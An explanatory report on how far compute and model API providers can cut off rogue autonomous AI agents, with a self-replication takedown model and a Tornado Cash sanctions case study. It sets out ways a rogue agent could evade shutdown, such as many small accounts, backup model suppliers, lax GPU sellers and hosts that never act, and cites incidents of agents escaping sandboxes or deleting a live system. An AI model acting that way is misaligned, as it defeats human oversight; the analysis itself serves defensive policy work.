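# How well compute and model API providers can act as chokepoints against autonomous agents

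## What an autonomous agent needs to keep running, and who can cut it off

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software over many steps without a person approving each one. People use such agents to write code, do tasks on the web and maintain servers. Usually somebody starts the agent, pays for it and can stop it. A rogue agent acts against the wishes of its developer and operator, or no longer has anyone directing it. It still needs a model, a computer to run on and usually money, and it will often have to get these from companies that could refuse.

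A service is a chokepoint when an activity depends on it and so few parties supply it that they can stop the activity by refusing to provide it. For autonomous agents, the main candidates are model APIs and compute. A model API provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A compute provider, such as a cloud company, rents out processors and servers. What either provider can do about a rogue agent depends on how the agent's parts fit together and where each part runs.

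### The parts of an agent

An autonomous agent is built around a model, typically a large language model, which on its own only takes in text and produces text. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might spot AI systems operating beyond human control, describes the other parts an agent needs. A program splits a goal into sub-tasks, sends the model a request at each step, reads the answer and carries out the action. Files and databases serve as memory over long jobs. Credentials (passwords and digital keys) give the program access to email accounts, code repositories and other services.

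These parts can run on different machines. Inference, which means running a trained model to get its outputs, needs the most computing power. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialized processors that AI models run on, and that some designs need seventy-two or more. The surrounding program can run on an ordinary laptop with an internet connection, so the model it uses is often elsewhere, in another firm's data center.

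An agent also has running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an agent could earn enough to cover them, and lists them as inference, outside tools, server rental and storage, crypto transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals the total of these costs.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, at a cost of about $75. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would pay for less than three days at that rate. But they also cite a system with a reported running cost of around a dollar an hour, which $200 would cover for more than a week. Whether an agent can support itself therefore depends heavily on which model it uses. It may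 not need an income if it can spend someone else's money or run on someone else's machine, and Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that a rogue agent would pay for its compute.

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. A Level 1 agent relies on a human sponsor for everything, and ending its process or revoking its credentials ends the agent. A Level 2 agent earns and spends its own money but still depends on one host, or on an account that requires an identity, so whoever controls that host or account can disable it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can start new copies of itself on other machines, so it can survive the loss of any one machine, and a provider has to keep finding copies instead of acting once as it would against a Level 2 agent. A Level 4 agent can also change its own code and tactics when platforms respond.

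### Noticing an agent and stopping it

For a chokepoint to work, someone has to detect the agent and someone has to be able to cut it off, and these may be different people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the two tasks and treats the cut-off as the easier one. According to the paper, shutting down AI systems confined to known data centers is relatively straightforward, while identifying which hardware a rogue system is using "could be very difficult or effectively impossible." A company can also stop an agent's activity in one place without knowing where the agent is. The AI company Hugging Face did this in July 2026, when it halted an intrusion by agents that OpenAI only later recognized as its own.

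Model API providers are best placed to see what an agent is trying to do, because every step of its planning reaches them as a request that they can in principle read. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers give up part of this view by letting enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. A provider can close one account or take the powerful but very blunt step of withdrawing a model from everybody. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt AI systems and how, describes one such withdrawal. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Perez also points out that after a withdrawal the agent's program keeps running and may still carry out instructions the model has already issued.

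Compute providers see less. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), they have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. This is probably enough to distinguish training a model from inference and to measure how much computing a customer has used. Finding out more, such as what data went into a model, requires direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues were also considering very large customers, with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent that rents a handful of processors would be a much smaller customer, and its bill would look like any other small business's. Once a compute provider knows which server to shut down, it can do so at will, though the program may start again elsewhere.

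Banks, card companies and crypto exchanges can see who pays whom and can freeze accounts, but they cannot see what a rented server is doing. The operator of a website or software service can see what the agent does there and can revoke its access, but Perez notes that the agent may then retry or find a substitute.

Whoever carries the network traffic can see which addresses a machine contacts, even when they can't see what it sends. The cybersecurity director in Bollinger and colleagues' study called watching for connections to the big inference providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." But this may not pick out rogue agents in particular, because, as the same study acknowledges, ordinary software developers now generate so much of this traffic that volume alone is a weak signal. A security engineer interviewed for the study said "we never really succeeded at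 that" about years of attempts to flag abnormal server behavior automatically.

No provider can take back an email or a payment the agent has already sent. The law also does little to make providers act. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of those in force covers the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply. A cloud company that shuts down a rogue agent will mostly rely on its own terms of service.

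### Three cases

Which of these companies matters depends on where the model runs. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) private, so others can use the model only as a service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. This gives three cases, which later sections refer to by letter.

| Case | Where the model runs | Who can still cut the agent off | What they can see |
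|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed model through an API | The model provider's servers | The model API provider; also whoever hosts the agent's program | The agent's requests and the model's answers, if logged |
| B: open-weight model on rented machines | A compute provider's servers | The compute provider; payment firms, less directly | Bills, hardware use and network connections |
| C: open-weight model on machines that the agent's side owns or has taken over | A private machine or a hijacked one | No seller of models or compute; perhaps the hijacked machine's owner, or the network and power suppliers | Very little, unless someone notices and reports it |

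In case A, the agent cannot take its next step without the model provider's servers. Bollinger and colleagues describe a common form in which the program and its memory are on the user's hardware and all the reasoning happens in the cloud. If the provider closes the account, the program cannot plan until it finds another model.

In case B, the model's developer cannot turn the agent off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described such a case in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He said an agent might arrange to run on outside hardware, and then "there's no one to turn you off." However, the company that owns the hardware can still turn the agent off if it finds out. An agent can also use an open-weight model through an API, because many companies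 host such models for paying customers. The host can log the requests, as in case A, but refusing to serve the agent is less effective when other hosts offer the same model.

In case C there is no bill, and no outside company can observe the model. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves almost no externally visible traces, and reports from people who happen to deal with it may be the only sign that it exists. Hardware limits case C. A software engineer in their study called models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart," and expected more dependence on the cloud partly because memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026. That judgment could soon be outdated as small models improve. It also applies less to an agent that has taken over someone's well-equipped servers, although the owner can shut them down, as can the compute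 provider if the servers are rented.

### Who, if anyone, is behind the agent

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* distinguishes a rogue AI acting by itself from an AI that a malicious person uses, for instance in a large cyberattack. The difference affects how well refusing service works, but a cloud company may be unable to tell which of the two it is hosting. A criminal who directs an agent can show an identity document, open a new account and restart the agent. An agent that no one directs has no identity document, so identity checks should hinder it more, at least until it gains access to someone else's account. The threat of prosecution can deter the criminal but not the undirected agent.

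A second distinction is how far the agent has got. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates four things that people tend to confuse: breaking in to other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration from the inside. In October 2026, he counted break-ins and breakouts as having already happened and the other two as hypothetical. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test it, can reach the open internet and do damage there. But its model remains on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the agent by stopping the model (case A). An agent that has fully escaped runs on its own copy of the weights, so the developer can no longer stop it this way.

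An agent can download an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights would first have to leave the company. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* names the AI itself, insiders and hackers as possible causes of an unauthorized deployment. For chokepoint purposes, a stolen closed model belongs in case B or C. Redwood Research also considers a model that runs without authorization inside the developer's own data center. The developer is then in effect the compute provider and would have to catch the model itself.

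Some researchers object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes were badly secured. He may well be right about the blame, but an agent can pursue its assigned task and still act against its developer's wishes, and someone then has to notice and cut it off.

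Chokepoints offer little protection against an agent that causes harm while using access it was authorized to have. In December 2025, an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage according to Bollinger and colleagues. To an outside provider, this would have looked like a customer doing authorized work.

### Why crypto is a useful comparison

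A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, each of which checks new entries against the same rules. No single company runs it, so none can reverse a payment on its own. People hold funds on it through a wallet, which is essentially a secret key that lets whoever has it spend the money. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and may be impossible for anyone, including its author, to change or remove. A mixer is a service that pools crypto deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace a withdrawal to the original deposit. People use mixers both for ordinary financial privacy and to launder money.

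An agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, but Qu and colleagues observe that it can hold a crypto wallet, which no one can disable on the blockchain itself. Some companies already sell inference and server time for crypto. *The Agent Economy* (2026) presents this financial independence as a goal, and proposes agents that own assets, make binding agreements through smart contracts, and have identities independent of any human operator.

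The larger reason is that financial regulators have already dealt with systems that supposedly had no one in charge. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned one such system directly, the crypto mixer Tornado Cash. Regulators have also required exchanges, where people trade crypto for ordinary money, to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which involve establishing who their customers are and watching for suspicious activity. Heim and colleagues cite the similar duties of banks as a precedent for giving compute providers a regulatory role, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strong KYC at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms to keep rogue AI systems from gathering resources. Because blockchains are public, researchers could measure how much activity ended after a crackdown and how much moved to another service (displacement),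 but nobody has a comparable record for rogue agents.

The parallel with smart contracts is inexact. A smart contract doesn't depend on any one host, because the whole network runs it and users pay a fee each time. An agent needs a steady supply of expensive inference from particular machines, which should make it easier to cut off. But unlike a smart contract, an agent can look for a new supplier.

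## Theory: when cutting off access stops an agent

The idea of controlling AI through its suppliers comes partly from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed giving US cloud companies similar duties. A year later, Heim and colleagues detailed how compute providers could help regulators. Both proposals focus on companies that train very large models, but a rogue agent would be a very different customer.

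### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Egan and Heim's immediate concern was a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these rentals, partly because they thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. Nobody can recall a chip after shipping it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

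Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer that wanted a very large amount of compute would have to prove that it was a registered company, name its directors and owners, and explain roughly what the compute was for. The provider would check the answers against government registries, watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a government profile of high-risk buyers. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that the customer is itself an AI, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself. They suggest making sure that whoever gets compute is a legitimate legal entity.

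Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects its machines and the models on them from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much computing. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they are doing what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends a customer's access.

Security matters against rogue agents because, if nobody can steal a closed model's weights, the developer can still stop an agent by refusing its requests (case A). Records help mostly after an incident, when investigators want to know which account the agent ran on and who paid for it, while verification might reveal the agent earlier. A provider that hasn't noticed anything itself can still act on a tip from a law enforcement agency. Heim and colleagues give a worm-like AI as an example of something a provider might disable. A provider that is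 unsure can reduce a customer's computing resources while it investigates.

Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible, and cloud companies do it routinely. But they judged it impossible at the time to shut off a particular model wherever customers run it, unless the provider looked at its customers' code or data. An agent with accounts under several names could therefore lose one and keep using the rest, even if all were at the same cloud company.

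### Why a small agent falls below the threshold

Egan and Heim suggested that full checks should start at about the amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, then its leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies can work out a customer's total from its bills. They would warn customers at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would either be over the threshold from the start or never come near it.

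Almost no single agent would get near it. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues described would spend $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, so roughly 1,800 of them would have to run for a full year to spend as much as that one training run. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines (case B) needs more hardware, but the eight to sixteen GPUs mentioned earlier are still far fewer than the thousands that Egan and Heim had in mind. They also note that orders of that size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. An agent renting a single server may never have to deal with a person.

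Both papers also leave out much of what an agent buys. Egan and Heim set aside inference, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, although they say the same roles could be useful there. Heim and colleagues also suggest waiving the rules for smaller customers. These choices were reasonable for overseeing a few AI developers without burdening everyone else, but they mean that neither scheme would do much about rogue agents as it stands.

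Regulators could lower the threshold, at a price. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite, and they argue that monitoring all AI computing would produce too much information to be useful. They do mention a compromise, which is a light identity check for every cloud customer and a thorough one above the threshold. An agent would meet only the light check, and how much that helps depends on how easily the agent can use somebody else's identity. (A later section covers what the law now requires.)

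US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their transactions into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with large training projects. A rogue agent wouldn't need to, since each copy of it is already a small customer, and even a very large population of copies might look like hundreds of unrelated small businesses. Providers might spot the pattern by sharing information, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged that US regulators had accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats.

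The other warning is that rules do little until someone enforces them. The reporting rules for US banks date from the early 1970s, but regulators didn't enforce them for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

### Earning, copying and takedown

For the agent's side of the contest, the most explicit model is that of Qu and colleagues. An agent reaches the second of their four levels of independence when it breaks even:

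E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is its expected revenue over some period, and C is its running costs over the same period. A Level 3 agent, which can copy itself to other machines and so outlast any one host, persists if

s > d

where s is the rate at which each running copy starts new ones and d is the takedown rate, the rate at which hosts and others find copies and shut them down.

Providers can affect both conditions. Closing an account raises the agent's costs, because it wastes work and may force the agent to use a more expensive supplier. Banning the agent from the platform where it earns money cuts its revenue. Qu and colleagues observe that most of the partly independent agents built so far rely on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in a platform's policies could ruin them. They also point out that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time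 or at everything. One lucrative niche or an occasional good month may be enough. Their main evidence that agents struggle to earn a living is a 2.5% success rate on freelance projects, but that figure is from 2025 and is too old to be very reassuring.

The two conditions are also connected, because an agent needs savings before it can pay for a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy earns $5 a day after costs and that starting a new one costs $50. Each copy can then start another every ten days, so s is 0.1 a day. If identity checks and failed sign-ups raise the cost of starting a copy to $200, s falls to 0.025. A provider can therefore slow an agent's spread by making new accounts harder to get, even if it finds none of the existing copies.

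Copying the agent itself costs almost nothing. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum post about agents that could spread like computer viruses, eggsyntax notes that the text files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes and take around a second to upload. The program that runs the agent is free to download, and the model stays with its provider. The remaining expenses are hosting and inference, which compute providers and model API providers sell.

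### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured these rates for real rogue agents. If there are N(0) copies at the start, the average number after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − d)t)

Let each copy start 0.1 new copies a day, or one every ten days. Everything then depends on the takedown rate.

| Takedown rate | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
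| 0.2 a day on every host | Halves about every 7 days |
| 0.05 a day on every host | Doubles about every 14 days |
| 0.2 a day on 95% of hosts, zero on the other 5%; new copies land at random | Shrinks at first, then doubles about every 76 days |
| The same, but every new copy goes to a host that never acts | Shrinks briefly, then doubles about every 7 days |

In the third row, the average takedown rate starts at 0.19, nearly twice the copying rate, yet the population eventually grows because some hosts never act. Copies on these hosts are never removed, and 5% of the new copies they start land on similar hosts, so their number grows at a rate of at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a day. Copies on the other hosts also start some new copies there before they are removed, so the growth rate settles higher, at about 0.009 a day.

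If 1,000 copies start out spread at random over the hosts, their number falls to about 240 in five weeks, which could be mistaken for a successful crackdown. The population then slowly recovers and is back at 1,000 after about 200 days. By then, more than half of the copies are on hosts that never act against them.

In this model, the population grows if any hosts are uncooperative, but how fast it grows depends heavily on their share. If the share is 1% instead of 5%, the population takes about a year to double. The result also depends on the unrealistic assumption that copies run forever once they reach a safe host. If 1% of them fail each day because they crash or run out of money, the growth in the third row stops.

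The worrying case is the fourth row, in which an agent learns which hosts never act and sends all its copies there. Qu and colleagues place this kind of adaptation only at Level 4. A few such hosts would then protect the agent almost as well as if no host ever acted, at least until they ran out of capacity.

The formula describes averages, and a small population can die out by bad luck. With a takedown rate of 0.05 (the second row), a lineage that starts from a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out, even though the population grows on average. If it reaches ten copies, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Acting early therefore helps a great deal. eggsyntax similarly warns that self-copying agents may be possible to suppress at first but much harder to suppress once they have spread and begun to evolve.

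### Fewer agents, or none?

Qu and colleagues dispute the claim, made by some people, that cloud companies, platforms and governments can simply prevent agents like these. They argue that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence," because an agent can spread over many providers and countries and hold its own money in a crypto wallet.

This claim seems too strong, because it conflicts with their own condition for persistence. If the takedown rate exceeds the copying rate on every host, each lineage eventually dies out, so control can determine whether a particular agent survives. The claim holds if some hosts never act, as in the third row of the table, or if the agent's side has its own machines and can pay to keep them running (case C).

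A small population of agents may persist simply because people keep releasing new ones. Suppose the takedown rate exceeds the copying rate by 0.1 per day, so that any existing population halves in about a week, but someone launches a new agent every week. Between one and two copies will then be running on average, indefinitely. Defenders never eliminate agents permanently, though most people would call keeping the number this low a success.

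Whether cutting off all but one or two copies of an agent is enough depends on what those copies can do. Qu and colleagues answer optimism about this by pointing out that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal but had lasting effects. Emotet, an example from eggsyntax, is malware that police in eight countries acted together against in 2021, seizing servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human operators with a business to rebuild, so it is better evidence about criminals who direct agents than about agents acting on their own.

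### Many copies, one account

The population formula assumes that hosts find and take down copies one at a time. In practice, many copies may depend on the same thing, so defenders could take them down together.

If 1,000 copies run on 1,000 servers and no host ever notices them, the takedown rate is zero, and the formula predicts that the population will double every week. But if all the copies send their requests to a closed model through one shared account, the model API provider can stop every copy from planning by closing that account, wherever the servers are.

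An agent's copies are quite likely to share one account, because copying is easy, as eggsyntax describes, and a new copy can inherit the old one's credentials along with its text files. The agent could spread its copies evenly over ten accounts so that one ban would stop only a tenth of them. But it would have to open and pay for ten accounts, and the copies would probably still send similar requests, which could help the provider find the other nine accounts after finding the first.

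A ban is much less effective if the copies can switch to another supplier. According to eggsyntax, agents of this type can use any model from any provider. When the post appeared in March 2026, eggsyntax thought only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which would leave an agent few alternative suppliers. But eggsyntax expected more models, including open-weight ones, to be good enough soon. If every copy already has a second supplier set up, a ban on the first account causes little more than a few failed requests.

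Money can be another shared dependency. Qu and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent's copies might handle their finances:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns.
- All copies use one wallet that the developer set up and can withdraw from.
- Each copy has its own wallet but pays part of its surplus into a shared one, like a tax.

With a single shared wallet, the developer can cut off every copy's funds by emptying the wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first because they let the developer profit. If so, the developers of the first self-copying agents may well be able to stop or at least hinder them, and a court could order those developers to do so if they can be identified.

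Identical copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so a security flaw in the program that runs them could let someone disable many at once. eggsyntax lists this as one of four ways to shut such agents down, along with action by hosts, model providers and whoever handles the money. It is unreliable because the developers of popular agent programs fix flaws quickly.

### What a smart contract and an agent need to survive

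The author of a smart contract pays a one-time fee to put it on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Users then pay to run it, so it stays available even if the author abandons it or goes bankrupt. In terms of the two conditions above, the contract has no upkeep to pay for and doesn't need to copy itself faster than it is taken down, as long as the network keeps running. Thousands of computers may already store a copy.

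An agent, by contrast, has to keep buying inference. At $75 a day, it would spend more than $2,000 in a month without income, and it stops if it can't pay. It also has to find a willing seller every day, while a contract can keep running without anyone's permission after the first transaction. An agent could keep its money, and perhaps its instructions, on a blockchain. It would still have to buy inference elsewhere, because running a large model on a system where many computers repeat every calculation is far too expensive.

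An inactive agent differs less from an unused blockchain contract, because its fifty kilobytes of text can also be stored for years at almost no cost. Cutting off inference stops the agent from acting but doesn't delete these files. If a person or a surviving copy later finds a new supplier, the agent can resume with whatever memories it had saved. A ban is therefore more like a suspension, and its length depends on how long every other supplier also refuses to serve the agent.

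A smart contract runs only when someone uses it, so authorities who can't remove the code can still try to deter people from using it.

### Could anyone shut down an escaped model?

Everything so far depends on how easily an agent can buy computing power from a seller who doesn't ask questions. In 2024, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, debated this at length. They discussed models that have escaped with their own weights (cases B and C), so no model API provider could help stop them.

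The more optimistic side thought that such agents would operate on the fringes of society and would constantly have to evade attempts to find them. The more work they did, the more visible they would become. They might well steal money, which would be hard to prevent, but stopping them from spending it on compute would be relatively easy.

Hjalmar Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, was less confident. Wijk had worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and thought that shutting down every rogue AI operation "might be quite tough". An agent with money would have to get GPUs, maintain any it hadn't rented from a cloud company, and avoid the people looking for it. None of this seemed to Wijk to require superhuman ability. GPUs are scattered around the world, many sellers barely check their customers, and a country that wanted the business could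 keep its rules lax. Another participant reported having rented three servers with eight high-end GPUs each the week before, without any identity check. That is only one case, involving a human whom nobody was trying to stop, but it suggests that blocking sales would have taken serious effort.

How conspicuous an agent is depends partly on the size of its model. In a rough calculation, Wijk imagined a very large model of about ten terabytes split across 20 such servers, or 160 GPUs. A customer renting that many would stand out, unlike one renting a single server, but would still be well below the threshold that Egan and Heim proposed. A weaker model could run on far fewer GPUs.

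People also disagreed about whether a cloud company would act even if told about the agent. A company will quickly cut off a customer who doesn't pay, but it may be slower to act on a complaint that a paying customer is secretly an escaped AI, particularly if the customer hasn't broken any law. The reply was that a cloud company can drop almost any customer. Hosting a rogue AI would be terrible publicity, and pressure from credit card companies might be enough to make the company act. However, somebody first has to notice the AI, and *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, another forum post, points out that it might earn its money honestly, by freelancing or running a software business, and so leave no victims to complain.

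The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Wijk agreed that limiting the scale of rogue agents was certainly possible, and would have been surprised to see them compete with legitimate companies that have many more GPUs, at least under normal conditions. The optimists mostly argued that rogue agents would stay small, and Wijk that a few would probably survive. Both can be true, as in the worked example where 1% of hosts never act.

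They differed more over what would happen if governments agreed to slow AI development. One participant expected that a world capable of such an agreement could also force rogue agents out of the compute market. Another thought that eliminating them completely might be considerably harder than the slowdown, and guessed that capable rogue AIs could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to succeed. During a slowdown, even agents that had stayed small would matter, because the companies that normally outpace them would be limiting their own progress.

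## The Tornado Cash sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers had made the contracts unchangeable in 2020, so the ban could work only if people stopped using the mixer or the companies between them and the contracts stopped providing access.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) said people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. OFAC had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months before it sanctioned Tornado Cash. But Blender.io was a business whose operators could close it, according to *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, blockchain data company Bitquery's audit of seven years of deposits.

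### What the mixer does

Ethereum payments are public, so anyone who learns which address is yours can see its balance and every payment made from it. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) explains how the mixer prevents this kind of tracing. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), such as 1 or 100 ETH, into a pool of identical deposits. The user's computer generates a secret and sends the pool's smart contract only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse.

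Later, the user submits a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit, but it lets the contract reject any second attempt to withdraw the same one. The contract then pays the money to an address with no history. No company ever holds the money or knows which withdrawal belongs to whom.

How well the mixer hides someone depends on how many other people use it. If 1,000 deposits are waiting in a pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from, but if there is only one deposit, the observer knows. The Treasury could therefore make the mixer less private for everyone who still uses it, including criminals, by scaring off some users.

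### Which companies acted

OFAC's order applied mainly to Americans and US companies. Within days, the mixer's main websites went offline, GitHub removed the project's source code, and Infura and Alchemy, which run computers that many wallets rely on to reach Ethereum, began blocking requests to the mixer. Some crypto exchanges also refused transactions involving its addresses, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers in Amsterdam.

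Some companies that issue stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to be worth a dollar each) can freeze their tokens at any address. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of these freezes with the dates of OFAC's announcements. Circle, which issues USDC, typically acted at almost the same time as OFAC. Tether, which issues USDT, was slower and less consistent, though it sometimes acted first. According to Bitquery, Tornado Cash's stablecoin pools went two full years without a deposit, and the risk of a freeze may be part of the reason.

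Relayers also mattered because they submit withdrawals, for a fee, on behalf of new addresses that have no ether to pay the network's charges. Unlike the contracts, relayers could be penalized. Bitquery found that three of the largest processed their last transaction within days of the announcement, and that seven of the ten largest never resumed.

The effects also spread to blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) studied copies of the mixer on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon and found nearly the same percentage fall as on Ethereum. They suggest this is because the major wallets use the same compliance software on all three.

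Some of the blocking affected the wrong people. In the first 48 hours, someone sent tiny amounts from the mixer to well-known addresses, including those of exchanges and the Ethereum Foundation. Liu and colleagues calculate that 12 ETH reached addresses that held at least 9 million ETH between them. Services that blocked any address that had received money from the mixer, such as the website of the lending service Aave, then shut out users who had done nothing wrong.

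### Why economists call it a natural experiment

The Tornado Cash sanctions come fairly close to a randomized experiment. The order took effect on a known day, the contracts were identical before and after it, and the blockchain holds a complete public record of both periods. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also checked whether anyone had expected the order. The price of TORN, the token whose holders vote on how to run the project, reached a local peak the day before the announcement and fell about 60% over the next few days, so the order apparently surprised traders.

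The experiment lacks a control group. Cristodaro and colleagues say they would have liked to compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that the sanctions hadn't affected, but there may not have been one. In *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, a University of Cambridge study, Wu and Bear (2026) found that average daily transactions on all of Ethereum's privacy tools combined were 48% lower under the sanctions than before them. They attribute the drop to legal uncertainty scaring people away from the whole sector.

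Neither Ethereum's September 2022 change in how it produces blocks nor the large swings in crypto prices in these years plausibly explains a collapse within weeks on three blockchains at once. Slower changes over the next few years are harder to attribute to the sanctions.

### How far use fell

All four studies found a large fall, but their figures differ quite a bit.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Fall |
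|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions on Ethereum | Average before and after the sanctions, January 2020 to December 2023 | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | ETH deposited | 966 days before and 957 days after | 71% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions with the main version of the mixer | Immediate effect | 97% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Within a month | Over 90% |

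The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The two lower figures are based on averages over long periods. The "before" average includes 2020, when few people used the mixer, and the "after" average includes some recovery. The two higher figures describe the drop from a busy period to the weeks right after the announcement.

The measured drop in Tornado Cash's use depends on the baseline and the unit. Bitquery's quarterly records show that the mixer received 3,004 deposits in the last three months of 2022. This is 78% below the quarterly average from the start of 2020 to mid-2022, but 87% below the spring of 2022, the busiest quarter before the sanctions. Compared with that spring, deposits fell by 90% in ETH and 94% in dollars. The dollar figure is larger because the price of ether had also dropped. The long averages are better for judging the sanctions as a whole, and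 the short ones for judging the initial shock.

The studies disagree more seriously about how much money the pools held. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools refilled after a rush of withdrawals, and that all but the largest-denomination pool held more on average than before the sanctions. They conclude that the mixer could still function. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a run in which money kept flowing out and the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months.

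Accounts of how the Tornado Cash pools' balance changed after the sanctions disagree, although they all draw on the same public ledger. Bitquery counted about 214,000 ETH in the pools at the end of June 2022, 88,000 at the end of September and 126,000 by June 2023. Figures from Liu and colleagues imply about 221,000 ETH on the day of the sanctions and 144,000 when they ended. The balance therefore fell very quickly and then partly recovered, so the steady drain that Cristodaro and colleagues describe looks like a mistake.

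But the recovery was also weaker than it appears in the New York study, whose "before" average includes early 2020, when the pools were almost empty. On that measure, the three smaller pools together gained about 2,400 ETH, while the pool for 100 ETH deposits, which holds most of the money, lost about 4,300. People hiding small sums had as many deposits to hide among as before. But far fewer new addresses used the mixer each week, so those deposits probably came from fewer people.

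### Block builders and the last willing supplier

A mixer transaction takes effect only once it is in a block, and Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds. Specialized companies called builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. The network randomly picks a proposer, who selects one of the builders' blocks, usually the one that pays the proposer the most. The proposer knows who built each block but can't see its contents before choosing. About 7,500 computers, called nodes, then check the block and add it to their copies of the ledger.

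Any of these parties could have refused to handle the mixer's transactions. Brownworth and colleagues call a party cooperative if it avoided processing them, whether or not the law required this. Many parties were outside the United States, and even for those inside, it was unclear what the sanctions required. They found that cooperation weakened with distance from the user, with users reacting most strongly, followed by builders. Some proposers accepted blocks only from builders who excluded the mixer, but the two largest, who proposed 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks from other builders too. There is no sign that nodes rejected any blocks.

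Money doesn't seem to explain the refusals to cooperate, because blocks that included mixer transactions earned 15% to 23% less in priority fees, the tips that users pay for faster processing. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. That may well be true of some builders, but others may not have bothered to install a filter, or may have thought the sanctions didn't apply to them.

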